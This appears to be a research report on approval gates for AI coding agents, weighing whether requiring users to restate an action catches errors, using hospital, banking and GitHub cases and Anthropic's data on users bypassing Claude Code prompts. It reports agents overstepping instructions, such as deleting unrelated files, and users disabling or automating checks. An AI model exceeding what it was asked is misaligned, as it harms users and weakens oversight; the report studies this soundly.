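Designers can also require restatement only for the few actions where an error would be serious. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing warnings less often reduced habituation. In their own follow-up, the share of people shown a plain dialog who responded to the new message fell from 47% after one dialog to 21% after 20. Those dialogs appeared within minutes, so the results show the effect of seeing fewer dialogs in a row, not of seeing one a week.

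The same results suggest that keeping dialogs rare helps people who click more than people who retype, since clickers lost attention with practice and retypers did not. But clicking is still unreliable when dialogs are rare, because more than half of the people who clicked missed the new message after just one earlier dialog.

The main benefit of requiring retyping only rarely may be the time it saves. At 13 seconds per prompt, a developer who faces 40 prompts a day would spend almost nine minutes retyping, but less than one minute if the gate required it for only four. The remaining 36 prompts would still need some other protection, and the developer might keep clicking through them from habit.

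## Do approvers abandon or switch off the check?

Many users of coding agents already avoid prompts that need only a click, so requiring them to type could lead more users to avoid the prompts. Hospital staff also skip restatements. On one ward, the share of patient handoffs that doctors restated fell from nearly all to a quarter in about 18 months. Software can make a check compulsory, but people then look for ways around it. In one hospital trial, an alert that was hard to override also delayed treatment that patients needed.

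### Four kinds of dropout

Suppose a gate asks the user to type the name of the database that an agent is about to delete. A user who doesn't want to do this can drop out in four ways:

- **Abandoning the action.** The user closes the prompt and either keeps the database or deletes it by hand.
- **Skipping the restatement.** The user approves without naming the database, perhaps by typing "x" into a box that accepts any text.
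- **Automating it.** The user pastes the name, writes a macro that enters it, or has a colleague answer every request.
- **Removing the gate.** The user turns the prompts off or gives the agent standing permission to delete databases.

When a user abandons an action because the check is annoying, the log shows a prompt that nobody approved. A caught error looks the same in the log, so a designer who counts every unapproved prompt as a success will count some abandoned actions as caught errors. The user's next actions can help distinguish the two. If an agent asks to delete a database and the user doesn't approve it but deletes the database by hand a minute later, they probably wanted it deleted.

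A skipped restatement is easier to detect than an automated one, because it leaves a blank or meaningless answer in the log, while automation enters a correct answer every time. Response times can reveal some automation, since nobody types "orders-archive" in a tenth of a second. But if a colleague answers for the approver, the answer looks genuine unless the log also records who gave it. *Applying the Theoretical Domains Framework to identify barriers and targeted interventions* describes this problem in two Australian hospitals, where medication software blocked nurses who lacked a particular authorization from giving drugs, and colleagues sometimes signed for them.

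When users switch off the check, its log records nothing because no prompt appears. To find these users, the designer needs a separate record of everything the agent did.

### Why counting only compliers misleads

People who put up with a tedious check are probably more careful than those who avoid it. Researchers who measure only the people who comply can mistake that difference for an effect of the check's design.

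Suppose 100 users each face one wrong target. With a one-click prompt, 50 careful users catch 30% of their errors and 50 hurried users catch 6%, for an overall rate of 18%. A restatement requirement then replaces the prompt. It doesn't help anyone notice errors, but it drives all the hurried users to switch it off. The careful users still catch 30%. Counting only the users who kept the requirement on would make restatement appear to raise the catch rate from 18% to 30%, even though 50 people had lost their only check.

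The remedy is to count everyone who was supposed to use the gate, including those who left, as in the previous section's worst-case calculation for the retyping experiment.

### How many users leave a one-click gate

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used its bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

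The 62% is the easiest figure to misread because it includes anyone who has ever clicked "don't ask again", even for a harmless test command. Someone who did that may still read every other prompt. The 25% is better evidence that people switch off the check, but it counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Some of those sessions may also run in isolated environments where a bad command can do little damage.

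The standing rules are more worrying than they sound. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything. If both percentages refer to all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the approval check's protection. Some probably didn't realize this, since "allow Python" sounds much narrower than "allow everything".

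Anthropic collected these figures itself and used them to argue for auto mode, but it had little reason to exaggerate how often customers bypassed its safety prompts before auto mode. The figures also record what users did, which makes them more reliable than a survey. Auto mode now ignores the broadest rules, though they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### What a longer check might do

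These users were avoiding a single click. There appears to be no published measurement of how many more would leave if they had to type, so the effect of a longer check has to be inferred.

Requiring a restatement would presumably lead more people to abandon or switch off the check, which could easily cancel a modest improvement in catching errors. In the invented example from earlier in the report, a click caught 18% of wrong targets, a copied restatement 31.5%, and a recalled restatement 76%. Suppose that 75% of sessions keep a one-click gate, in line with Anthropic's figure for bypass mode, and that sessions without a gate catch nothing. The click then catches 13.5% of all errors. To match that, a copied restatement would have to stay on in at least 43% of sessions, and a recalled restatement in only 18%.

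The risk of abandoning a restatement requirement depends on what protection replaces it. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so a user who switches to auto mode may be safer than one who keeps the requirement. A user who switches to bypass mode doesn't have the classifier as a backup.

Typing may also matter less than the interruption. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for him to review. A prompt at 10:05 would have stopped the work for the night, whether it required him to click or to type a database's name. Someone like him may find ten prompts that require typing more tolerable than a hundred that require a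 click.

The same engineer goes back to approving each action when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. An engineer at Gusto also checks every tool call by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and both engineers use auto mode for most of their work, so they are not a random sample. Still, they accept a slower check when they can see what damage an error would do. Fewer people would probably abandon or switch off a restatement requirement that covered only those actions than one that covered every command.

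### Read-back when somebody is watching

Hospitals have better evidence on how long people keep up a restatement, because observers have stood near the staff and counted.

Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, studied a 25-bed children's unit in West Virginia. When one shift of doctors hands its patients over to the next, the person taking over is supposed to summarize what they have heard. After an intensive training program, an observer recorded this summary in 97% of handoffs. About 18 months later, the unit introduced software that organized the patient list, and the observer found a summary in 25% of 222 handoffs. After a one-hour refresher lecture by the chief resident, the figure rose to 37% of 206 handoffs.

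The lecture improved other parts of the handoff much more. For example, the share of handoffs with a to-do list rose from 42% to 91%. The summary may be harder to restore because it is the only required part that comes from the listener. Once the speaker has finished, both doctors can leave without it and feel the handoff is complete.

Residents blamed infrequent retraining and said newer doctors had never properly learned the method. Some also complained that the software made handoffs redundant for long-term patients and too long for simple cases. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* found even less restatement. Only one participant ever summarized what they had heard, and that participant did not do so systematically.

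Compliance was higher in emergency care. Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, observed a trauma center in Milwaukee, where doctors call out orders while the team treats a badly injured patient. Staff repeated most of those orders aloud, but the paper cites an earlier study of pediatric trauma care that found far less repetition.

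| Setting | What people were supposed to restate | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Children's unit, after training | Patient handoff | 97% |
| Same unit, about 18 months later | Patient handoff | 25% |
| Same unit, after a refresher lecture | Patient handoff | 37% |
| Milwaukee trauma center | Medication order | 73.5% (111 of 151) |
| Milwaukee trauma center | Blood order | 61.9% (13 of 21) |
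| Earlier study of pediatric trauma care | Spoken order | 26% |

The range is wide partly because the tasks and definitions differ. Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition of an order, however little the order contained. None of the 21 blood orders named both the product and the blood type, and 11 named neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood." A nurse who repeats those words complies with the rule without saying which blood to use. An incomplete order had previously led staff at the hospital to give O-positive blood to a woman with O-negative blood.

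Written records can't replace an observer. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes a hospital that audits patients' charts as well as watching staff. The charts showed that people did not always follow the read-back procedure, but a chart can't reveal that someone recorded a read-back without performing it. An approval gate's log has the same limitation when a script supplies the answers.

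### Pointing and calling outside the railways

No railway appears to have published an observed compliance rate for pointing and calling. The best available figures are managers' reports from a hospital that encouraged the practice.

Kyoto University Hospital (2016) surveyed its department heads in the summer of 2015, after reports of mix-ups involving patients and body parts had increased. The heads said whether they recommended pointing and calling, and whether most of their staff did it or hardly anyone did:

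| Type of department | Recommended it | Said that most staff did it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' departments | 15 of 29 | 8 of 25 |
| Nursing units | 31 of 31 | 26 of 27 |
| Other departments | 12 of 14 | 6 of 14 |

The hospital concluded that people knew about the practice and even recommended it without doing it. That conclusion fits the doctors and the other departments better than the nurses. But a head of nursing who recommends a practice has an obvious reason to say that the unit follows it, so the figure of 26 out of 27 could be much too high.

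An experiment with nurses gives some reason to doubt that approvers will always do the check. In *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, Matsushita and Kobayashi recreated the daily work of giving injections with 27 nurses, who carried out only 20% to 70% of the necessary safety checks. The nurses did even fewer when they had several problems at once, which suggests that haste makes people skip checks.

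Embarrassment is another reason. According to AllAboutLean's *Japanese Standard Pointing and Calling (Video)*, Japanese workers were reluctant to point and call at first, and overcoming this took some effort. People also forget. In Today's Hospitalist's *To prevent ordering errors one hospital is bringing read backs*, a doctor who introduced bedside read-backs says people remember a necessary step 85% to 90% of the time at best.

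Only some of these reasons apply to people approving agent actions. Nobody can forget a prompt that stops the agent until they answer. A user typing alone has no reason to feel embarrassed, though one who has to say "delete orders-archive" aloud in a shared office might. Haste and doubt about the check's usefulness apply as much as they do in hospitals, and a developer who has restated 200 correct targets has good reason for doubt.

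### Making the check compulsory

Software can enforce a restatement in a way that a hospital rule can't, as the locked order screen at Montefiore did. A low rate of spoken read-back therefore doesn't mean people would skip a check that software enforces.

But when enforcement stops people from switching off the check, it can lead them to automate it instead. At Nuro, Vorwerck writes, engineers "hated babysitting approval prompts," but the company's security and legal concerns ruled out skipping permissions entirely. An engineer started building a tool that sent each proposed action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. This may well have been safer than having tired people click "yes".

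A restatement that the user copies from the screen would be easy to automate, because a script can read the database's name there and type it into the box. A restatement from memory is harder if the script can't read the agent's target. Leaving the target off the screen won't help if it also appears in a log that the user's scripts can read.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made its check harder to automate. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a system that blocked orders for drugs that can be dangerous together. To continue, a doctor had to get a password that changed every day from a hospital pharmacist and select a reason from a list.

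Doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts, or 65%. The system made them choose a reason, but for nearly all of the overrides they chose "others", which gave the hospital no information. A gate that requires users to explain why a deletion is necessary would run a serious risk of similarly uninformative answers. The risk is lower when users must enter the database's name, because software can check it.

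The overrides weren't necessarily errors. Nasuhara and colleagues searched patients' records for up to 28 months after the prescriptions and found no harm from the combinations. The doctors may have had good reasons that they didn't bother to record.

A designer who counted every canceled attempt in the hospital's log as a prevented error would have made the system look far more effective than it was. The log contained 1,449 alerts, but many came from the same doctor ordering the same drugs for the same patient on the same day. Some doctors clicked "cancel" thinking it would dismiss the alert, found that they had canceled the order, and started again. Others canceled on purpose, then reconsidered and ordered the drugs anyway. Merging same-day repeats reduced the total to 531, and merging repeats from later visits reduced it to 170.

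### An alert that doctors could barely override

Enforcement can also stop actions that should go ahead. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic combination that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

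When a clinician in the test group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order and showed an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering the one accepted reason, that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, called the override "deliberately inconvenient". In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was the hospitals' usual practice.

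After 57% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of equivalent cases in the comparison group. The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, even though clinicians could barely override it.

But the alert interfered with the care of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin one and three days late. Their records showed no harm from this, but the university's review board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to the comparison group.

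Only 52 patients in the test group had orders that triggered the alert. If all four patients were among them, the alert delayed or prevented needed treatment for about one patient in 13. Strom and Schinnar couldn't say whether this harm outweighed the benefit, because the trial counted changed orders, not the bleeding that those changes prevented. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, as this trial did. Most of the studies that measured patients' outcomes also found a benefit to patients, but the review noted this trial's treatment delays and, in another study, a rise in surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic use.

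The trial's main measure had the same weakness as a log that counts every unapproved prompt as a success. A clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would have counted as a "desired response", just like one who avoided a dangerous combination. The researchers found the delays only because they also checked each month for unintended consequences.

A restatement requirement is less drastic than this alert, because it lets the action run once the approver gives the right answer. It could still cause a similar delay if the gate rejects a correct answer or the approver can't answer in time. Suppose an agent detects that a server is leaking customer data and asks to shut it down. An engineer who agrees but can't remember whether the server is "web-eu-14" or "web-eu-41" has to look it up while the leak continues.

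Penn Medicine's hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. An approval gate could similarly send a mismatch to a second person who can see both the agent's target and the approver's answer and can release the action. This only works if that person responds quickly, so the designer should measure how long the gate delays correct actions as well as how many wrong ones it stops.

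## Which errors survive a correct restatement?

An approver can restate an action accurately, with full attention, and still approve something harmful. A user who types "orders-archive" before the agent deletes "orders-archive" has confirmed only that the names match. The user may be wrong to want that database deleted, or the command may do more than delete it. Restatement is therefore mainly a defense against slips. Asking for a reason or a predicted consequence could also expose some mistakes, but there is much less evidence for this.

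### Correct answers, harmful actions

Suppose the user wants "orders-archive" deleted because they think nobody needs it, but the finance team still takes figures from it every month. The agent picks the right database and the user types the right name, but finance still loses its data.

A user can also restate a command without understanding it. Suppose an agent proposes `git clean -fdx` to fix a program that won't build. The user thinks "clean" means deleting temporary files and copies all 14 characters correctly. The command deletes every file in the folder that Git, a program for tracking versions of code, isn't tracking. That includes files the developer told Git to ignore, such as local settings and passwords that may exist nowhere else. Hiding the command wouldn't help, since a user who doesn't know it can't recall it. The user could instead describe what they want, such as "clear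 out the build files", but a language model comparing that description with the command might well accept it.

The harm may also lie in an option that the user doesn't have to restate. Some database services make a final backup before a deletion unless the command includes an instruction to skip it. If the agent's command includes that instruction, the user can type "orders-archive" correctly and still end up without a backup. A payment can have the right payee and amount but repeat every month. A gate could require the user to restate every option, but this would be tedious for a long command. Claude Code's auto mode instead requires a user who clears a blocked action by message to name the detail that makes it dangerous.

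The approval prompt may show a summary that differs from the action that will run, so the text the user restates must come from the action itself.

Elastic, a software company, describes how a list can change by accident after people have reviewed it. Before changing settings on its GitHub repositories, the company sent its engineers a spreadsheet of about 350 repositories to review, but didn't require the owners to confirm anything. About a week later, three days before the change began, staff wrote an extra script to find repositories whose configuration didn't say whether they were public or private. The script treated these as private without checking GitHub, so it wrongly included 63 public ones. Even an engineer who had retyped every name in the spreadsheet couldn't have caught this error, because it was introduced later. A gate should require a restatement of the final list, and a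 new one if the list changes.

These cases limit what even a good gate can achieve. In the invented example earlier in this report, a recalled restatement caught 76% of wrong targets. If 40 of every 100 harmful actions have the wrong target, the same gate would stop about 30 of the 100. Stopping the 60 with the correct target would depend on the approver noticing something the restatement doesn't cover.

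### How HTTPie lost 54,000 stars

HTTPie is a program that developers use to send requests to web services. In early 2022, its creator accidentally made its GitHub repository private. This permanently erased the project's 54,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and its list of watchers, who receive news of changes.

HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* explains that the developer meant to hide the HTTPie organization's empty profile page, as he had just done on his personal account. But GitHub keeps a personal profile page in a repository with the same name as the account, in his case "jkbrzt/jkbrzt", and an organization's in one called ".github". He overlooked the difference and hid the main project instead.

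HTTPie quotes two warnings from the confirmation box. One was "You will permanently lose all stars and watchers of this repository," and the other called the change "a potentially destructive action". HTTPie doesn't mention having to type anything. However, one version of GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* tells users to type the repository's name to verify that they are changing the correct one. GitHub's *About repository visibility changes*, written for a version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, includes the same step. The person making the change therefore probably had to restate the name, although neither set of instructions establishes what his dialog contained that day, and he may have pasted the name.

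If he did type the name, recalling it instead of copying it might not have prevented the mistake. The project is now listed as "httpie/cli" on HTTPie's page, but it is "httpie/httpie" in HTTPie's April 2022 copy of the story on DEV Community. He would have expected the profile page to have that same name if he assumed that organizations followed the same pattern as personal accounts. If he had been asked which repository he wanted to hide, he could have typed "httpie/httpie" from memory, and it would have matched the project's name exactly.

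The warnings didn't help because he already knew that hiding a repository erases its stars, but he thought this one had none. According to HTTPie, the dialog looked the same for an empty repository as for one with a decade of history and 55,000 stars and watchers. It described the general effect but left out the number of stars, which would have revealed his error. HTTPie recommends that such dialogs show what the user is about to lose, and omit the warning when there is nothing to lose, so that people don't learn to ignore it.

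GitHub changed the dialog soon after HTTPie published its account. In a later version of GitHub's instructions, the user clicks to confirm that they have the correct repository, then clicks "I have read and understand these effects", without typing a name. Those clicks might not have helped him either, because he understood the effects and believed he had the correct repository.

Once he noticed, he couldn't make the project public again until GitHub had finished erasing its stars, which took half an hour. HTTPie argues that services should first mark data as deleted and erase it later. That would protect users from mistakes as well as slips, because recovery doesn't depend on why the user approved the action.

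### Copying a code next to the wrong account number

In the HTTPie case, the warnings left out the information that mattered, but bank customers have made similar errors with the relevant information in front of them. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied a check in which the bank texts the customer the payment details and a code. The customer is supposed to read the details, then copy the code into the bank's website to approve the payment.

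According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants played customers of a simulated online bank and made several payments. The researchers altered the account number in some of them, so that the message showed a different number from the one the participant intended. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, report how often people missed the change:

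| Change to the account number | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the digits | 79% | 21% |
| One of eight digits | 39% | 61% |

Their summary gives percentages without the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise they are. iTnews also describes the larger change as "five or more digits", which is more than half of eight. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main result, that people miss small changes far more often than large ones.

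Everyone who approved an altered payment must have copied the code correctly. Copying a code, like number matching, isn't a restatement, but it shows that an approval step can draw people's attention to the wrong part of the screen. A gate that makes the user type "orders-archive" could do the same if the dangerous part of the command is an option at the end.

A bank could instead ask the customer to copy the last four digits of the payee's account number from the invoice, then compare them with the payment. This would still miss a change confined to the first four digits. The gate can check only the details the approver restates, so a designer who shortens the restatement to save time has to accept errors in the details left out.

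Customers may also check the payment against the wrong source. *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices and secretly changed the account number on the second payment. The bank's confirmation page showed the changed number. Many participants checked their payment against that page instead of the original invoice, and a majority didn't check it at all. People with technical backgrounds were less likely to be fooled. These results support having approvers take the value from their own records, though a customer who doesn't check voluntarily may also copy it from wherever is easiest.

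Alzomai and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't have to compare long account numbers themselves, and proposed that customers photograph the payment on the computer screen so that the phone can compare it with the bank's message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the phone read the details correctly 49 times. A system that blocked a payment whenever the phone couldn't read the photo would have stopped almost one correct payment in five, though phone cameras have improved since 2010.

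*User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, 2016) describes a scheme that removes the comparison. The customer enters the account number and amount in a trusted app or device, which converts them into a 16-character code. The customer then types this code into the computer, and the bank reads the payment details from it, so the bank pays the amount and account that the customer entered.

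An approval gate could do the same by inserting the user's answer into the command. If the user typed "orders-archive", the gate would delete that database, even if the agent had chosen a different one. This would correct a wrong target instead of just blocking it. But the agent would still supply the rest of the command, including any instruction to skip the backup. Kiljan and colleagues also note that their method applies only when the user provides the payment information, so it wouldn't help someone who has asked an agent to find the right target.

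### Asking for a reason

Asking why the user wants something done might expose errors that asking about the target can't. The closest evidence is from Lambert's alerts, which asked clinicians for a missing diagnosis and led them to abandon more orders before signing.

Many clinicians also answered the question. The number of conditions added to patients' records rose from about 20 to 65 for every 100 orders that met the criteria for an alert. Clinicians who reviewed the charts judged 88% of the added conditions accurate at one health system and 90% at the other. These results are much better than those of the Japanese hospital where doctors nearly always gave "others" as their reason. One likely explanation is that the alerts offered a short list of relevant conditions, and the patient often had one of them.

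But a doctor can give an accurate reason for a poor decision. Suppose a doctor means to prescribe hydroxyzine for itching but picks hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, from the list. An alert prompts the doctor to select the condition the drug is for and offers high blood pressure. The doctor realizes that something is wrong and catches the slip. Suppose instead that the patient does have high blood pressure, and the doctor wrongly believes that hydralazine is the best treatment. The doctor truthfully selects high blood pressure and signs the order without discovering the mistake.

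Lambert's study wasn't designed to measure how often the alerts prevented mistakes. It counted a wrong-drug error only when the clinician switched to a drug with a similar name within ten minutes. If the question had made a doctor reconsider the treatment and choose an unrelated drug, that improvement wouldn't have been counted. Lambert suggests that the alerts made clinicians more aware of the link between the patient, the drug and the condition, but acknowledges having no direct evidence of what they were thinking.

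The hospitals also limited the alerts to drugs with a few well-defined uses. A person may have dozens of legitimate reasons to delete a database, and "we don't need it anymore" would fit almost any of them. A reason is more useful if it includes a factual claim that software can test. If the user says that nobody has opened "orders-archive" for a year, the gate can check when it was last opened.

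### Asking what will happen

A gate can also ask the user to predict what the action will do. If GitHub's dialog had asked, "How many stars will this repository lose?", HTTPie's creator would presumably have answered "none". The software could have compared that answer with the actual number, 54,000, and stopped. He would have needed only an expectation that could be checked against the facts, even if he didn't suspect an error or know the correct name.

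The same approach could help in the case of the finance team. Suppose the agent has the right target, "orders-archive", but its command also deletes the backups:

| What the gate asks | What the user answers | What the records or command show | Error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which database do you want deleted? | "orders-archive" | The target is "orders-archive" | None |
| When did anyone last use it? | "More than a year ago" | Finance used it yesterday | A false belief about the database |
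| Will a backup remain? | "Yes" | The command deletes the backups | An overlooked option |

The second question exposes a mistake, since the user's intention rests on a false belief. But it only works because somebody thought to ask about recent use. If the problem were instead a law requiring the company to keep its orders for seven years, the user could answer all three questions correctly and the deletion would still be wrong. The user might also guess without knowing the answer, and a mismatch would then be better evidence of what they remember than of whether the action is wrong.

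For facts like these, the designer could show the answer instead of asking a question. A message such as "Finance used this database yesterday" might be enough to stop the user. But even with the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, users still approved some bad requests. Asking first and then showing the answer might catch some of those, because the user would have to state a belief before seeing the evidence against it. This would also take longer, so a trial would have to show that it catches enough extra errors to justify the time.

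### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Research on cognitive forcing steps tests this idea more broadly. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, these steps worked better than explanations, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating. The participants were making individual decisions with AI recommendations, not approving agents' work.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, ran an experiment with 214 people who used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Three groups answered short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft, and a fourth answered none. The first group identified the plan's assumptions, the second considered how the result would change if the system altered a key step, and the third did both.

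The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their preferences didn't match what worked best. Asking both kinds appeared ineffective or even harmful.

This is encouraging for approval gates because mistakes often rest on unstated assumptions. A user who has to state what deleting "orders-archive" assumes might think of the finance team or the backup, while restating the database's name gives them no reason to think of either. The result also suggests some caution about asking for predictions, since the "what if" questions were less effective, although imagining a change to a plan isn't quite the same as predicting what the plan will do.

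The participants were reviewing drafts, which they could correct afterwards. Someone approving a command may know less about how it works and have no chance to correct it. Software also can't easily check whether a user has identified the right assumption, so the benefit depends on the user's effort, and a user may just write "I assume this is fine" after forty prompts in a day.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most methods of reducing overreliance address decisions with a correct answer, and fewer address tools that people use continuously while they work. Approving an agent's actions resembles both, because each prompt requires a decision and interrupts the user's work.

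Besides the psychiatric study in which forcing steps failed, *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A user can check in seconds when somebody last opened a database. But reading a forty-line script to confirm an agent's account of it may take longer than writing the command, and having to restate that account wouldn't make the script easier to check.

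The same review describes research in which people who saw only part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the complete solution relied on them even less. Hiding information can therefore help users catch one kind of error but make another harder to catch. To catch a wrong target, a gate should hide the agent's choice until the user has named their own. It should then show the full command and its effects before anything runs, so that the user has a chance of catching other mistakes.

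## When is a restatement worth its time?

Restating an action takes only a few seconds, but agents' errors may be so rare that people spend hours typing for each extra error they catch. Those hours can be worthwhile to protect a live database but not a test server. For routine actions, automated review seems to catch more errors than restatement and takes almost no human time. Restatement makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious, lasting damage and whose target the user already knows.

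### The break-even condition

A restatement requirement is worth its cost if:

p × d × L > t × w + f

- **p** is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- **d** is the extra share of errors that restating catches, beyond what a click would catch.
- **L** is the loss averted by catching an error.
- **t** is the number of seconds that restating adds.
- **w** is the value of one second of the approver's time.
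- **f** is the expected cost, per prompt, of wrongly blocking a good action.

Suppose that d is 0.25 and t is 6.6 seconds, the reported time for re-entering a patient's details in the Montefiore trial. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions, people have to restate 4,000 actions to catch one extra error, which takes about 7.3 hours. If it is wrong once in 100, they have to restate 400, which takes 44 minutes.

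The values of p and d are assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured d for agents. At Montefiore, re-entry prevented 24 more of every 100 wrong-patient orders than a click did, which is close to the 0.25 assumed for d, but those clinicians were checking their own orders. The 6.6 seconds used for t is probably a little high, because clicking takes time too.

To compare time with losses, suppose an approver's time is worth $72 an hour, or two cents a second. Each restatement then costs 13.2 cents in time. Suppose also that typing errors make the gate reject 2% of correct answers, and that each takes 30 seconds to sort out. That adds 1.2 cents, for a total of 14.4 cents per restatement. The losses in this table are also invented:

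| What a wrong action would do | Loss | Restating pays if the agent is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the wrong test server | $5 | 1 in 9 |
| Delete a day's work | $500 | 1 in 870 |
| Delete the live orders database | $50,000 | 1 in 87,000 |

The loss matters so much because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while typing a name always takes a few seconds. False blocks can also cost more than the typing. If one restatement in 1,000 delayed an urgent action at a cost of $500, false blocks would cost an average of 50 cents per restatement (f), almost four times the cost of the typing.

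*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an AI system that can either act on its own answer or pass the task to a person. If the person's time costs $1 and an error costs $100, the system should hand over any task where it is less than 99% likely to be right. The rule has no equivalent of d because it assumes no further errors once a person takes over. For a reviewer who catches a quarter of errors, the threshold would be 96%.

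### How often agents choose the wrong target

p depends heavily on the user's instructions. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks in which they might do more than the user asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. If agents were wrong that often in real work, restatement would take less than three minutes of typing for each extra error caught. But the researchers chose tasks that would reveal this behavior, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

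*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for managing servers and software. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions didn't specify the right one. Signs that an action could do widespread damage had surprisingly little effect on whether agents went ahead. We therefore can't assume that p is lower when L is high.

Naming the database in the original request therefore reduces p, and the user can then restate the name without having to look it up.

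Agents may also be improving. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found that problems became less common over time, though a growing share of them involved agents breaking the user's constraints. They identified problems from developers' objections, so they would have missed errors that nobody noticed.

### Fading attention and approvers who leave

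Each extra catch takes longer if restating becomes less effective with practice. At one wrong action in 1,000, halving d to 0.125 raises the time per catch from 7.3 hours to 14.7, and a fall to 0.05 raises it to almost 37. Practice also makes people faster, which partly compensates. At St. Barnabas, the time per check fell by about 35%, so d could fall by the same proportion without changing the time per catch.

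Some approvers will also switch the requirement off. Suppose that a share s of the people who used to click keep it, and the rest move to a mode with no check at all. If a click catches a share c of errors, the people who leave lose that protection. The net gain in errors caught is:

s × d − (1 − s) × c

The next table uses 0.25 for d and 0.136 for c, which is the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment:

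| Share who keep the requirement | Net extra errors caught | Typing time per extra catch, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 7.3 hours |
| 80% | 17% | 8.5 hours |
| 50% | 6% | 16 hours |
| 35% | None | – |

If d also halves, the requirement catches fewer errors than a click once 48% of people have left.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents cause damage when they act without these prompts.

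Experienced users are more likely than new users to stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%, so they are still supervising it. Interrupting works well when an agent is gradually going off course, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

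### Automated review

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, about 75 percentage points more than the people who clicked. If one action in 1,000 were wrong, the classifier would catch about one more error than they would in every 1,300 actions, and it would take almost no human time. It would also wrongly block about five harmless actions in that span, assuming the 0.4% rate from an earlier version. Anthropic says the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block.

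The classifier may catch subtle errors less reliably than clearly dangerous commands. But it would have to perform far worse than Anthropic reports before typing a restatement took less time per routine error caught.

A restatement can still catch errors that the classifier misses, but there are fewer left to catch. If the classifier misses 11% of wrong actions, their rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,100. Catching one more through restatement then takes 67 hours of typing and costs about $5,200, including false blocks. That is worth paying to protect a $50,000 database, but not to protect a day's work.

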